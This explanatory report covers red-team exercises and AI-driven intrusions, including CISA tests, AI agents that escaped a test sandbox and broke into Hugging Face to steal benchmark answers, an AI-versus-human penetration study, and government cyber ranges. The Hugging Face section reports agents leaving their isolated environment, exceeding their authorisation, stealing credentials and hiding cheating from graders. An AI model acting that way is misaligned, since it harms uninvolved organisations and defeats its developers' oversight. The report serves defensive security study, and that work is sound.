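During the joint phase, CISA found that defenders responded faster to known techniques and could detect methods they had previously missed. It calls these improvements measurable but gives no figures. The defenders knew by then that there was an intruder to find, and CISA reports no second unannounced attack. The results are good evidence that the defenders learned something, but weak evidence that they would notice a new intruder they weren't expecting.

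### What a list of flaws would have missed

The agency was already scanning its Solaris servers for vulnerabilities. A complete list of unpatched flaws would have included the Oracle one, and fixing it promptly would have closed one of the two entrances. But CISA's 16 numbered findings concern problems such as unread alerts, excessive trust between networks, and security staff who could not quickly change detection rules because other teams controlled the tools. None is a missing patch. These weaknesses affect whether an organisation notices and contains an intruder, and a scanner would not have reported them.

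The case is much weaker evidence of how common these failures are. CISA chose the agency without explaining why, and it also carried out the attack, judged the response and wrote the account. The findings also describe the agency in 2023, before it rebuilt many of the systems involved. An eight-month exercise is hard to repeat whenever a stronger attacking model comes out, though software could frequently rerun some checks, such as searching shared folders for passwords.

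### Later exercises

A shorter exercise, which CISA (2024) announced in November, went better for the defenders. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test that a critical infrastructure organisation had requested. Phishing failed because the organisation used a security product that the red team did not know about. The team then found a *web shell*, a hidden page for running commands on a server, probably left over from an earlier security test. The organisation's security staff had warned about the outdated software on that server, but management had accepted the risk. Staff later put a protective filter in front of the server but left the filter in monitoring mode, so it blocked nothing. Finding the flaw achieved little because it was not fixed, and the earlier test had probably made the server easier to attack.

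CISA told this organisation how the red team had got in, as it had told the federal agency. This time the defenders searched for the intruder and, over several weeks, removed much of the red team's access. They left it with a foothold on only four machines and kept it away from many sensitive systems. One clue was that an administrator's key was being used at unusual times. Strong passwords also helped, as the team tried to crack those of 115 service accounts and failed every time.

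The red team still took over the Windows domain about two weeks after getting in, and the defenders missed most of its activity there. The two sides eventually agreed that the defenders would watch without blocking so that the exercise could continue. A real intruder might not have got as far. But the defenders started hunting only after CISA's warning, and fully containing the intruder would have meant shutting down a server that hundreds of systems depended on.

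The exercise ended with 13 staged events meant to provoke a response. When a fake ransomware program appeared on nine employees' screens, only two reported it. In another event, the red team created a powerful administrator account and no alert appeared, because the alert was switched off. The organisation turned it on, the red team repeated the action, and the alert worked. Such a test covers little of an intrusion, but it is small enough to repeat after every change. It also provides before-and-after evidence, which the SILENTSHIELD account lacks.

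In August 2026 CISA published a more useful comparison, covering two exercises it had run at the same time, with similar methods, against two organisations that had requested them. At a government services organisation, the red team took over the domain and reached sensitive systems. The defenders did not notice, and the red team read their email to check that they hadn't. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describes thousands of false alarms at this organisation, many of which ranked as more serious than the real ones. Staff looked at some alerts that the red team had caused, but could not work out who owned the affected system and dismissed them.

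The other organisation, a water utility, isolated three phished computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). That is faster than the average breakout time of 29 minutes that CrowdStrike reports. The red team had to continue from an assumed breach, and then took over the domain and gained access to every employee's email. But the defenders quarantined a machine on the route to the network that controls the utility's equipment.

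Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, treats this as a success for the utility. That is fair for the first intrusion, but the second half of the exercise shows why quick detection is not enough. The utility had left a password in a readable file, and some of its accounts lacked a second login check. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, attributes the utility's speed to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act, not to a bigger budget. Two organisations are too few to prove this, but the explanation is encouraging for a hospital that cannot afford a full-time red team.

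### The programme after the cuts

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's temporary cost-cutting body, began ending contracts at CISA. Christopher Chenoweth, a penetration tester on one of them, wrote that DOGE had cut his entire red team and its support staff on 28 February, affecting more than 100 people, and a second red team the following week. Thomson reported his account in The Register. CISA denied laying off its red team. It said that it had ended contracts without affecting its own employees and that its red teams "continue their work without interruption". Both accounts could be true if contractors did much of the work, but CISA did not say how many testers remained. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* also counts red-team members among the probationary employees who lost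 their jobs.

By 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency was ending six free assessments for infrastructure operators, including reviews of how well operators could contain ransomware. The assessments were questionnaires, not red-team exercises, and CISA called them redundant. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, doubted that anyone else would offer similar help at a price these operators could afford.

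Red-teaming has continued in some form. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that the two exercises published that August were recent. But both organisations had volunteered, and CISA's 2025 statement did not mention SILENTSHIELD, so it is unclear whether CISA still attacks federal agencies without warning. If it has stopped, an agency can hire its own testers to surprise its defenders, but it cannot authorise them to continue into a partner's network, so the routes between agencies would probably go untested.

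## The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its live systems, took many credentials, and copied private data and source code. Nobody had authorised or intended the intrusion. CISA's red teams had done much the same to a federal agency, but they were human testers with legal authority.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models had left their isolated test environment and reached the internet. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must find and exploit vulnerabilities. Hugging Face believes the models broke into its servers to steal the answers.

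Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent the first part of those roughly four and a half days preparing elsewhere. They were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. About 44% of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the forensic report by the IT company noze.

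### From an uploaded dataset to the internal network

Hugging Face's servers automatically open datasets that strangers upload, for example to show a preview of the first rows. The agents uploaded datasets that abused two flaws in this process. One let them read files on the machine processing the dataset, and the other let them run commands on it. A filter restricted which remote addresses a dataset could load its contents from, but it ignored local files.

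The agents also used genuine accounts. On 10 July they found 14 working access tokens, which act as passwords for programs, in a public dataset on the site. OpenAI describes this in the technical report it published in August.

An organisation that assumes breach expects software that opens strangers' files to have flaws, so it keeps anything valuable off the machines that run that software. Hugging Face did not apply least privilege where it would have been most useful. Its processing machines held production credentials, so even the first flaw, which did not let the agents run code, gave them keys to other systems.

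The times in this table come from OpenAI's report and noze's summary.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours since first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A processing machine gives away its credentials | 0 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on such a machine | 11 |
| 11 July, 19:53 | They control the server underneath it | 15 |
| 11 July, 22:43 | They gain administrator access beyond the first cluster | 18 |
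| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code | 44 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | 58 |

A *cluster* is a group of servers under common management. Hugging Face had several, which should have provided segmentation, but one shared account connected them. Someone had given that account full administrator rights by mistake, apparently years earlier. noze considers this single line of configuration more useful to the agents than every zero-day they used. OpenAI, which places this step around midnight, describes narrower access, with administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the ability to start a highly privileged program in another. In both versions, the segmentation gave very little protection because one account could cross it.

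Permissions limited what an agent could reach in at least one case. One of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, took over a processing machine and obtained its temporary credentials. It could read information about that machine, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Agents running on a more capable research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, started from a similar position but got further by using a captured machine's identity to request new credentials.

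Short-lived credentials also failed to slow the agents for long. The agents found a key that Hugging Face used to sign its access tokens, so they could make valid tokens whenever they needed them. Token expiry offers no protection in that situation until the defenders replace the signing key. noze argues that such a key should never be stored among secrets that an ordinary program can read.

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of the programs that process datasets. They had credentials for production databases, several cloud services, the company's internal messaging platform and its private network, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They used the private-network credentials to connect an outside machine as if it were an employee's computer. This bypassed the network restrictions protecting the source code, and they downloaded four private repositories.

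### Alerts over a weekend

Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the intrusion. A language model sorts through the company's security alerts to separate real signals from noise, and the combination of several signals exposed the agents. But according to the forensic report, several security tools produced alerts during the attack, and nothing raised their priority or put them together in time. These accounts can both be true if the system made the connection late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend made the delay worse.

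The defenders cut the agents' network access on Monday, about 58 hours after the first leak. This was quick compared with the five months that CISA's red team went undetected, but far too slow against these agents. A response within three hours of the first command on Saturday afternoon would have come before the agents controlled the underlying server and well before they reached other clusters.

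Disconnecting the machine would not have been enough, though, because the agents had shared the first stolen credentials with one another by 05:04 on Saturday. Cancelling every credential the machine held would have been much easier if it had held only a few.

The agents' traffic was hard to recognise as hostile because they exchanged commands and results through ordinary public websites and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. A list of suspicious addresses would not have included any of these. Limiting outgoing connections to a few approved destinations would have helped more, but a processing machine at Hugging Face needs to connect to Hugging Face, so the company would also have had to restrict what the machine could write there.

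Decoys might have worked better. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the early probes were individually too minor to escalate. It recommends planting many fake credentials and systems, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. The agents in this intrusion repeatedly tested the credentials they found, so a fake key stored beside the real ones might well have set off an alarm early on Saturday morning, though someone would have had to be on duty to respond.

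### Responders without a usable model

After containing the intrusion, the investigators had to work out from more than 17,000 recorded events what the agents had done. The agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. The records were also full of misleading material, including the agents' long monologues and test code that looked like malicious software. Reading the records by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used AI models to analyze them.

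Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but their safeguards blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and exploits and ask what the code did. An attacker might submit the same text to get a broken exploit working, and a safeguard that checks only the text can't reliably distinguish the two uses. Hugging Face stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

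The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Fortune (2026) reported that this decision drew even more attention than the attack. Running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company, whereas sending them to an outside provider would have given them another place to leak from. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face estimates that it would normally have taken days.

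A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the agents had taken, according to noze. That search alone would have given no reason to replace the others, which the investigators found after GLM-5.2 helped them work out the encryption. Hugging Face began to replace everything as a precaution, but finding the remaining secrets helped the recovery by showing which credentials to replace first.

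Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model that they can run themselves. Providers can also loosen restrictions for approved defenders, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this after the attack. But approval may take too long during an incident, and an intruder could take over an approved account. SANS says that defenders should have a tested model as their fallback and should not count an exception process as one.

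The advice is easier for an AI company to follow than for most organisations. Hugging Face had suitable hardware and staff who run models professionally. The hospital in the earlier examples has neither, and would probably do better to hire an incident-response company that already has a tested model. Either way, the model has to run on machines the intruder cannot reach, and its conclusions need checking against the original records, because an attacker can fill a log with text designed to mislead the model.

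### Rebuilding and replacing

Hugging Face fixed the two flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the machines they had compromised. It also replaced the affected credentials and asked its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Two other changes address how the agents spread. The company tightened its *admission controls*, the rules for what may start running in a cluster. The agents had started programs with access to the underlying server's whole disk, and stricter rules can block such programs regardless of who starts them. Hugging Face also stopped ordinary programs in the cluster from reaching the cloud service that issues a server's own credentials. These controls would have been useful before the attack, when the two flaws were still unknown, because they do not depend on knowing how an intruder gets in.

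It is difficult to replace every exposed credential after an intrusion. On 20 July, a week after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, but it is unclear whether any of the others still worked.

The danger was clearer in OpenAI's own network, where on 19 July agents running a different internal model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used it to make themselves administrators of a server in OpenAI's research network. This did not require a malicious program already running on the server, so searching for such programs would not have kept them out. Agents in the same network went on to read 956 secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

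### What the investigators could establish

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked about the stolen credentials it had found, and both companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used for storage.

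Hugging Face had not identified the culprit from the agents' behaviour. In its first announcement, it suggested that the agents used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. It did not consider that they might be part of a developer's own test. A company attacked in this way may never learn who was responsible unless the operator comes forward.

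The evidence on customers' data is fairly reassuring. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related set of tests. The agents also read an internal database but did not change it, and network traffic records rule out bulk copying, according to noze. Those records did not stop the intruder, but they are a good example of an assume-breach measure because they helped show what the intruder had not done. However, the agents copied some private data into public datasets, where someone else could have found it.

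Accounts of what the agents did to Hugging Face's source code differ slightly. noze reports that the agents could change the code, but that a review found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI later reported that the agents had modified a private repository and proposed a change, which triggered an automated test that ran their code. The proposal never became part of the product, and the agents' separate copy of the code was deleted. The accounts may differ because OpenAI's includes changes that did not remain. The published packages matter most to people who use Hugging Face's software, and their digital fingerprints matched the expected values, so the agents had not tampered with them.

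Several things are less certain:

- **The number of actions** is a minimum, since it includes only those the investigators could recover. They also deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material.
- **The motive** is an inference, though a strong one. The agents searched for test material and took it, and 93% of the tasks that they discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.
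- **Independent confirmation** is limited. The detailed accounts come from the victim and from the company whose models did the damage.

Redwood Research and METR, two AI safety organisations, reviewed the models' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. Their review mostly covers the period between 7 and 13 July and includes roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They did not examine OpenAI's response or its planned repairs.

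### OpenAI's new controls

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws they had identified and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

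The staff made an error of judgement in June. They knew that the agents were doing something unexpected, but they were also running a test in which agents were supposed to attack things. Microsoft's blue team faces a similar ambiguity and treats every intrusion as real until it can prove otherwise, a rule that would have stopped the test.

OpenAI has redesigned its research network on the assumption that an attacker may compromise any single program, service or machine in it. It has limited outgoing connections to a small set of approved destinations and put riskier tests inside virtual machines, which isolate them better from the underlying server. Two independent layers of network controls surround these tests, so that one flaw should not open a route out. The company is also adding decoys and more monitoring, and building tools to shut down a whole class of tests quickly. It accepted that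 its first emergency controls would slow research.

OpenAI is also making wider use of software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff had already received an alert in June, and it did not stop anything. The more important change is that staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

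OpenAI also recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to attack their systems continuously. The agents would test *security invariants*, which are conditions that should always hold. An invariant for Hugging Face might be that a machine that opens strangers' files can never reach the source code. This is a good use of continuous red-teaming because small configuration changes can break such a rule without anyone noticing. OpenAI is still working towards autonomous testing itself, and its initial assessments rely on its existing security and red-team processes.

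A list of accounts with full administrator rights should have exposed the shared account at Hugging Face without an AI red team, provided someone read the list and asked why the account was on it.

### What a deliberate attacker would do differently

The incident shows that AI agents can carry out an entire intrusion against a working company, including finding new vulnerabilities, without a person directing them. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed, because Hugging Face is an unusual target in having to open files from anyone, and OpenAI had given its agents far more computing time than its customers can normally buy.

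OpenAI describes the incident as a successful attack on "hardened production environments", which seems to overstate the strength of the defences. The agents found unknown flaws, but misplaced keys and excessive permissions let them extend their access. CISA's human testers relied on similar mistakes in 2023. Hugging Face draws a more useful conclusion in its forensic report: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

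The damage was also small compared with the access. The agents held credentials for production databases and permission to change source code, and they used them to look for the answers to a test. With the same access, a criminal group could have demanded a ransom, and a hostile government might have hidden malicious code in software that other companies install. Hugging Face was largely lucky in what the agents were looking for, and its small losses are no evidence that the defences contained the intruder.

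A deliberate attacker would probably take more care to stay hidden than the agents did. The agents encrypted their traffic and spent part of the last day cleaning up. They also tried to conceal cheating from the software that graded them, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. But they were noisy, and they left detailed logs on an outside machine they had taken over. Hugging Face retrieved those logs and based its reconstruction on them. An attacker who deleted them would have left investigators with only the company's own records, which were much harder to interpret.

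Stealth also has drawbacks for the attacker. An intruder who makes a hundred careful moves over a month gives up much of the advantage of speed and gives defenders more time to notice an odd login or a touched decoy. The extra time helps only if defenders keep their logs for longer than the attacker is prepared to wait. Automatic isolation therefore matters most against a fast intruder, while long-lived logs that the intruder cannot alter matter most against a slow one.

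OpenAI reports that, in later tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's commercial products. This is encouraging about accidental attacks but provides little evidence about deliberate ones, because a criminal can write different instructions or, like some of the attackers in the NCSC's November warning, use an open-weight model.

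## AI agents and human testers on a university network

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the AI agents in a 2025 study had permission to attack their target, a large research university's live network. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, also paid ten professional penetration testers to attack the same machines. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that one version of ARTEMIS, an agent system they built, outscored nine of the ten testers.

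### Rules and scoring

The target was the university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Each tester started with an ordinary student's permissions. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month, set repair deadlines according to severity and required intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems.

Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work. The researchers compared them with two versions of ARTEMIS and six existing set-ups: Codex, Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo, and CyAgent with two different models.

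ARTEMIS is a harness in which a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and gives them to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. When a session ends, the system summarises its progress and starts another, so it can keep working for many hours. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated the supervisor's job among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

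The rules prohibited destroying data, disrupting services and phishing. A researcher watched each agent at all times and could kill the program, shut down its machine or cut its connection. A member of the university's IT staff watched the network for signs of trouble. No agent left the agreed scope.

A tester's score was the sum, over all valid findings, of *T* + *W*, where *T* is technical complexity and *W* is a weight for severity. *W* runs from 1 for a merely informative finding to 8 for a critical one. To get *T*, the researchers rated how hard the flaw was to find (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each from 1 to 10:

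- *T* = *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw
- *T* = *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed that it existed

For example, ARTEMIS found management systems that accepted default passwords or none. This flaw was critical but easy, with *D* and *E* both 3, so it earned 14 points. ARTEMIS also reported a critical flaw in the department's name servers, with *D* = 2 and *E* = 8. Exploiting it would have earned 18 points, but judging by its total score, ARTEMIS only confirmed the flaw, which earned 8.4 points.

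### Second place, at a professional's price

| Rank | Tester | Valid findings | Share of submissions valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
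| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The study's abstract gives an 82% validity rate for ARTEMIS and a cost of $18 an hour for some versions, against $60 for a professional, but the 82% rate and the $18 cost come from different versions. The version with the 82% rate came second and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half its submissions were wrong or duplicates. Both prices cover only the use of the models. A researcher also watched the agent, and if that time had cost $60 an hour, the $18 version would have cost $78 an hour.

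The scoring also helped ARTEMIS because it deducted no points for false reports. A penalty of three points for each would have put the better version in third place. A real customer's staff would have to spend time checking false reports.

The harness strongly affected the results. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS but 19.4 in CyAgent. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and found nothing, yet ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal. In 2025, at least, a model's refusal did little to stop anyone who could write a different harness.

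The ranking is less certain than the finding that agents could compete. Ten professionals are a small sample, and the winner had studied the network from outside before the official start. The researchers also designed a "v2" of ARTEMIS after comparing an agent's approach with one participant's, and it is unclear whether v2 was the version that came second. Most importantly, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore measured how well agents find weaknesses, and gives almost no evidence about whether they could get past defenders.

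### Where the agents did better and worse

When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent to pursue it, and up to eight sub-agents ran in parallel. One professional noticed a badly configured directory server but moved on and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS exploited the same kind of server straight away.

Both versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, although only the first ten counted, while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. One old server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load its login page. The professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS worked from the command line, ignored the problem and got in.

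In other cases, ARTEMIS failed because it struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS found the page and reported some minor faults in its settings, but missed the serious one. The best professionals tended to keep exploring a weakness to see what further access it gave them, whereas ARTEMIS usually submitted it and moved on.

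Some of its false alarms had the same cause. ARTEMIS reported that default passwords worked on one system because the server answered with a code meaning "OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. Lin and colleagues expected agents that can use graphical interfaces to reduce these problems.

The professionals' results are a good reason to use several testers. Together, the professionals found 49 different valid vulnerabilities. Only two of these were found by most of the testers, and nearly all the others were found by just one or two people each. The best tester found 13, so a hospital that hires one excellent tester, or runs one excellent agent once, will probably miss most of its vulnerabilities.

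### Simulated company networks in 2026

The models in the ARTEMIS study are now more than a year old. The best evidence on newer models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for attack exercises. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network, with about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps.

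In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported in May that a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. An organisation that retests only when a model with a new name comes out would have missed that improvement.

AI agents also perform better with more computing. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing brought a roughly similar gain in performance, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. A defender who tests with little computing may therefore underestimate what an attacker with more could do with the same model.

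But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its ranges, including The Last Ones, had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, which made them easier to attack. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange*, which introduced an open set of test networks, still concluded that AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

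By December this was out of date for at least one kind of network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, failed in every run.

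Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. The headline figure is from its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but again no team monitored the network and responded to attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold.

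That error makes Zero Energy poor evidence about breaking in from outside, but it is close to the situation that assume-breach security plans for. Well-designed barriers slowed the best model by most of a day but did not stop it. The water utility in CISA's exercises isolated its phished computers within 20 minutes, so 15 hours should be ample time for alert defenders. That much time would not have helped the federal agency that failed to notice human red-teamers for five months.

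It is much less clear whether the agents would have stayed hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security evaluator Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in all its individual network-attack tasks but in only 52% of the tasks that tested evasion. Its predecessor had scored 51% on evasion, so the model had barely improved at it, though it had improved at other skills. The model also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. These results suggest that monitoring is still very useful, even against an agent that can get through most barriers.

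Criminals may soon have similar abilities without safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability. Even so, a defender who tests with today's best closed model may get a few months' notice of what low-budget attackers will be able to do.

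### A continuous red-team cycle

AISI has tried this kind of search on its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its research platform (a copy used for testing changes), and they found and fixed several real problems. To make such a search continuous, an organisation has to keep what it learns and know when to start again. For the hospital in the earlier examples, the cycle might work like this:

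1. Choose the scope. The hospital picks the patient portal and asks whether an intruder could get from there to the patient records. It excludes medical equipment and gets the portal supplier's written permission.
2. Attack. Some agents start on the internet and others on the portal server itself, so that a strong front door does not hide weak barriers behind it. AISI plans to separate these starting points in its next version of Zero Energy.
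3. Verify. A separate program reproduces each finding from a clean start. A person checks anything that would be expensive to repair, because two of the better ARTEMIS version's 11 submissions were invalid even after an automatic check.
4. Rank. The hospital puts first whatever lies on a route to the records, however minor, as the FBI advises.
5. Repair. Each finding gets an owner and a deadline. If the agent used an old shared password, the owner changes it and also finds out why it was still valid.
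6. Retest. The hospital repeats the original attack, then lets agents look for ways around the repair.
7. Add the attack to a permanent test set. A harmless version, such as an attempt to open a connection that should be closed, runs automatically from then on. If somebody reopens the connection two years later, the test fails that day.
8. Repeat. The permanent tests run after every change. Agents make a fresh search after a major change, or when a more capable model becomes available.

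Retesting needs care because an agent can fail even when nothing has been repaired. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, three new attempts would all fail about 34% of the time without any repairs, and it would take nine failures in a row to bring the chance below 5%. Replaying the exact attack is a more reliable way to check a particular repair because it doesn't depend on the agent finding the attack again.

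The permanent tests cannot replace fresh searches, though, because they show only that old attacks still fail. A company that tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen only failed attacks. GPT-6 Astra then compromised the same, unchanged network in every completed run.

### The EU's three-year test

European financial law requires testing much less often. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo *threat-led penetration testing* at least every three years, according to the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. Despite its name, this is a full red-team exercise on live systems. The regulator can ask a firm to test more or less often.

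*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the test. They cover systemically important banks, the largest payment firms and insurers, major trading venues, and the institutions that clear trades and hold securities. Authorities can exempt a firm when its risks do not justify the test.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A small control team, sworn to secrecy, plans the test and chooses which critical functions to include | Scope due within 6 months of notice |
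| Threat intelligence | An outside company studies who might attack the firm and how, and the control team picks at least three scenarios | About 4 weeks |
| Attack | Testers attack live systems without the defenders' knowledge and report progress weekly | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | Both sides write reports, replay the attack together and try out what the testers could not | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |
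| Remediation plan | The firm gives each finding a cause, a planned repair, an owner and an expected completion date | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |

A firm that runs the shortest permitted attack but otherwise takes all the time allowed needs about 60 weeks to get from notice to remediation plan, not counting delays at the authority. In AISI's tests, less than eight months passed between the first completed attack on a weakly defended network and a perfect record on a hardened one.

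The European Commission justifies such an elaborate test by arguing that an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation, not the whole firm with its people and procedures. The test is secret because staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual. It also has to last long enough for the attackers to go through every stage. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still carry out the later stages.

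These tests also go slowly because an attack on a bank's live systems could interrupt payments or corrupt data, with effects on other firms. The rules therefore require an outside team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of such tests and two more testers with at least two years each.

This convincingly supports testing people and procedures with human red-teamers, as CISA did at the federal agency, but it only weakly supports relying on a three-year interval to keep up with attackers. DORA also requires other tests. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, says firms should test critical systems at least once a year, and also after incidents and larger changes to their technology. It does not list the arrival of a stronger attacking model as a reason to test. A bank could sensibly run agents against its network throughout the three years and use human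 testers for what agents do badly, such as finding out whether managers would shut down a payment system in time.

### How constant testing can do harm

The first danger is an outage. Lin and colleagues warn that even a large scan can overload a service much as a deliberate attack would. The EU's rules let the head of the control team suspend a test in an emergency, but suspending it does not restore a machine that has already crashed. AISI avoided this risk by searching a staging copy. The hospital could let agents explore a copy freely and then run only the harmless permanent tests on the live portal.

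Testing can also expose data. An agent that opens a database to prove it has access will read real patients' records, and it may send those records to another company if its model runs on that company's servers. Planting fake records for agents to find, as Microsoft does for its red team, means that testers mostly don't need to use real ones. The EU's rules also require testers to securely delete any passwords and keys they captured.

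A store of findings is worth stealing because it describes exactly how to break in and may include working exploits. The hospital should keep it away from the ordinary network, give very few people access, and limit how fast it grows. If agents confirm 20 flaws a week and staff repair 12, the hospital will have 416 unrepaired findings after a year. Beyond a certain point, more searching mainly adds to what a thief could take, and the hospital would do better to pause the search and spend the money on repairs.

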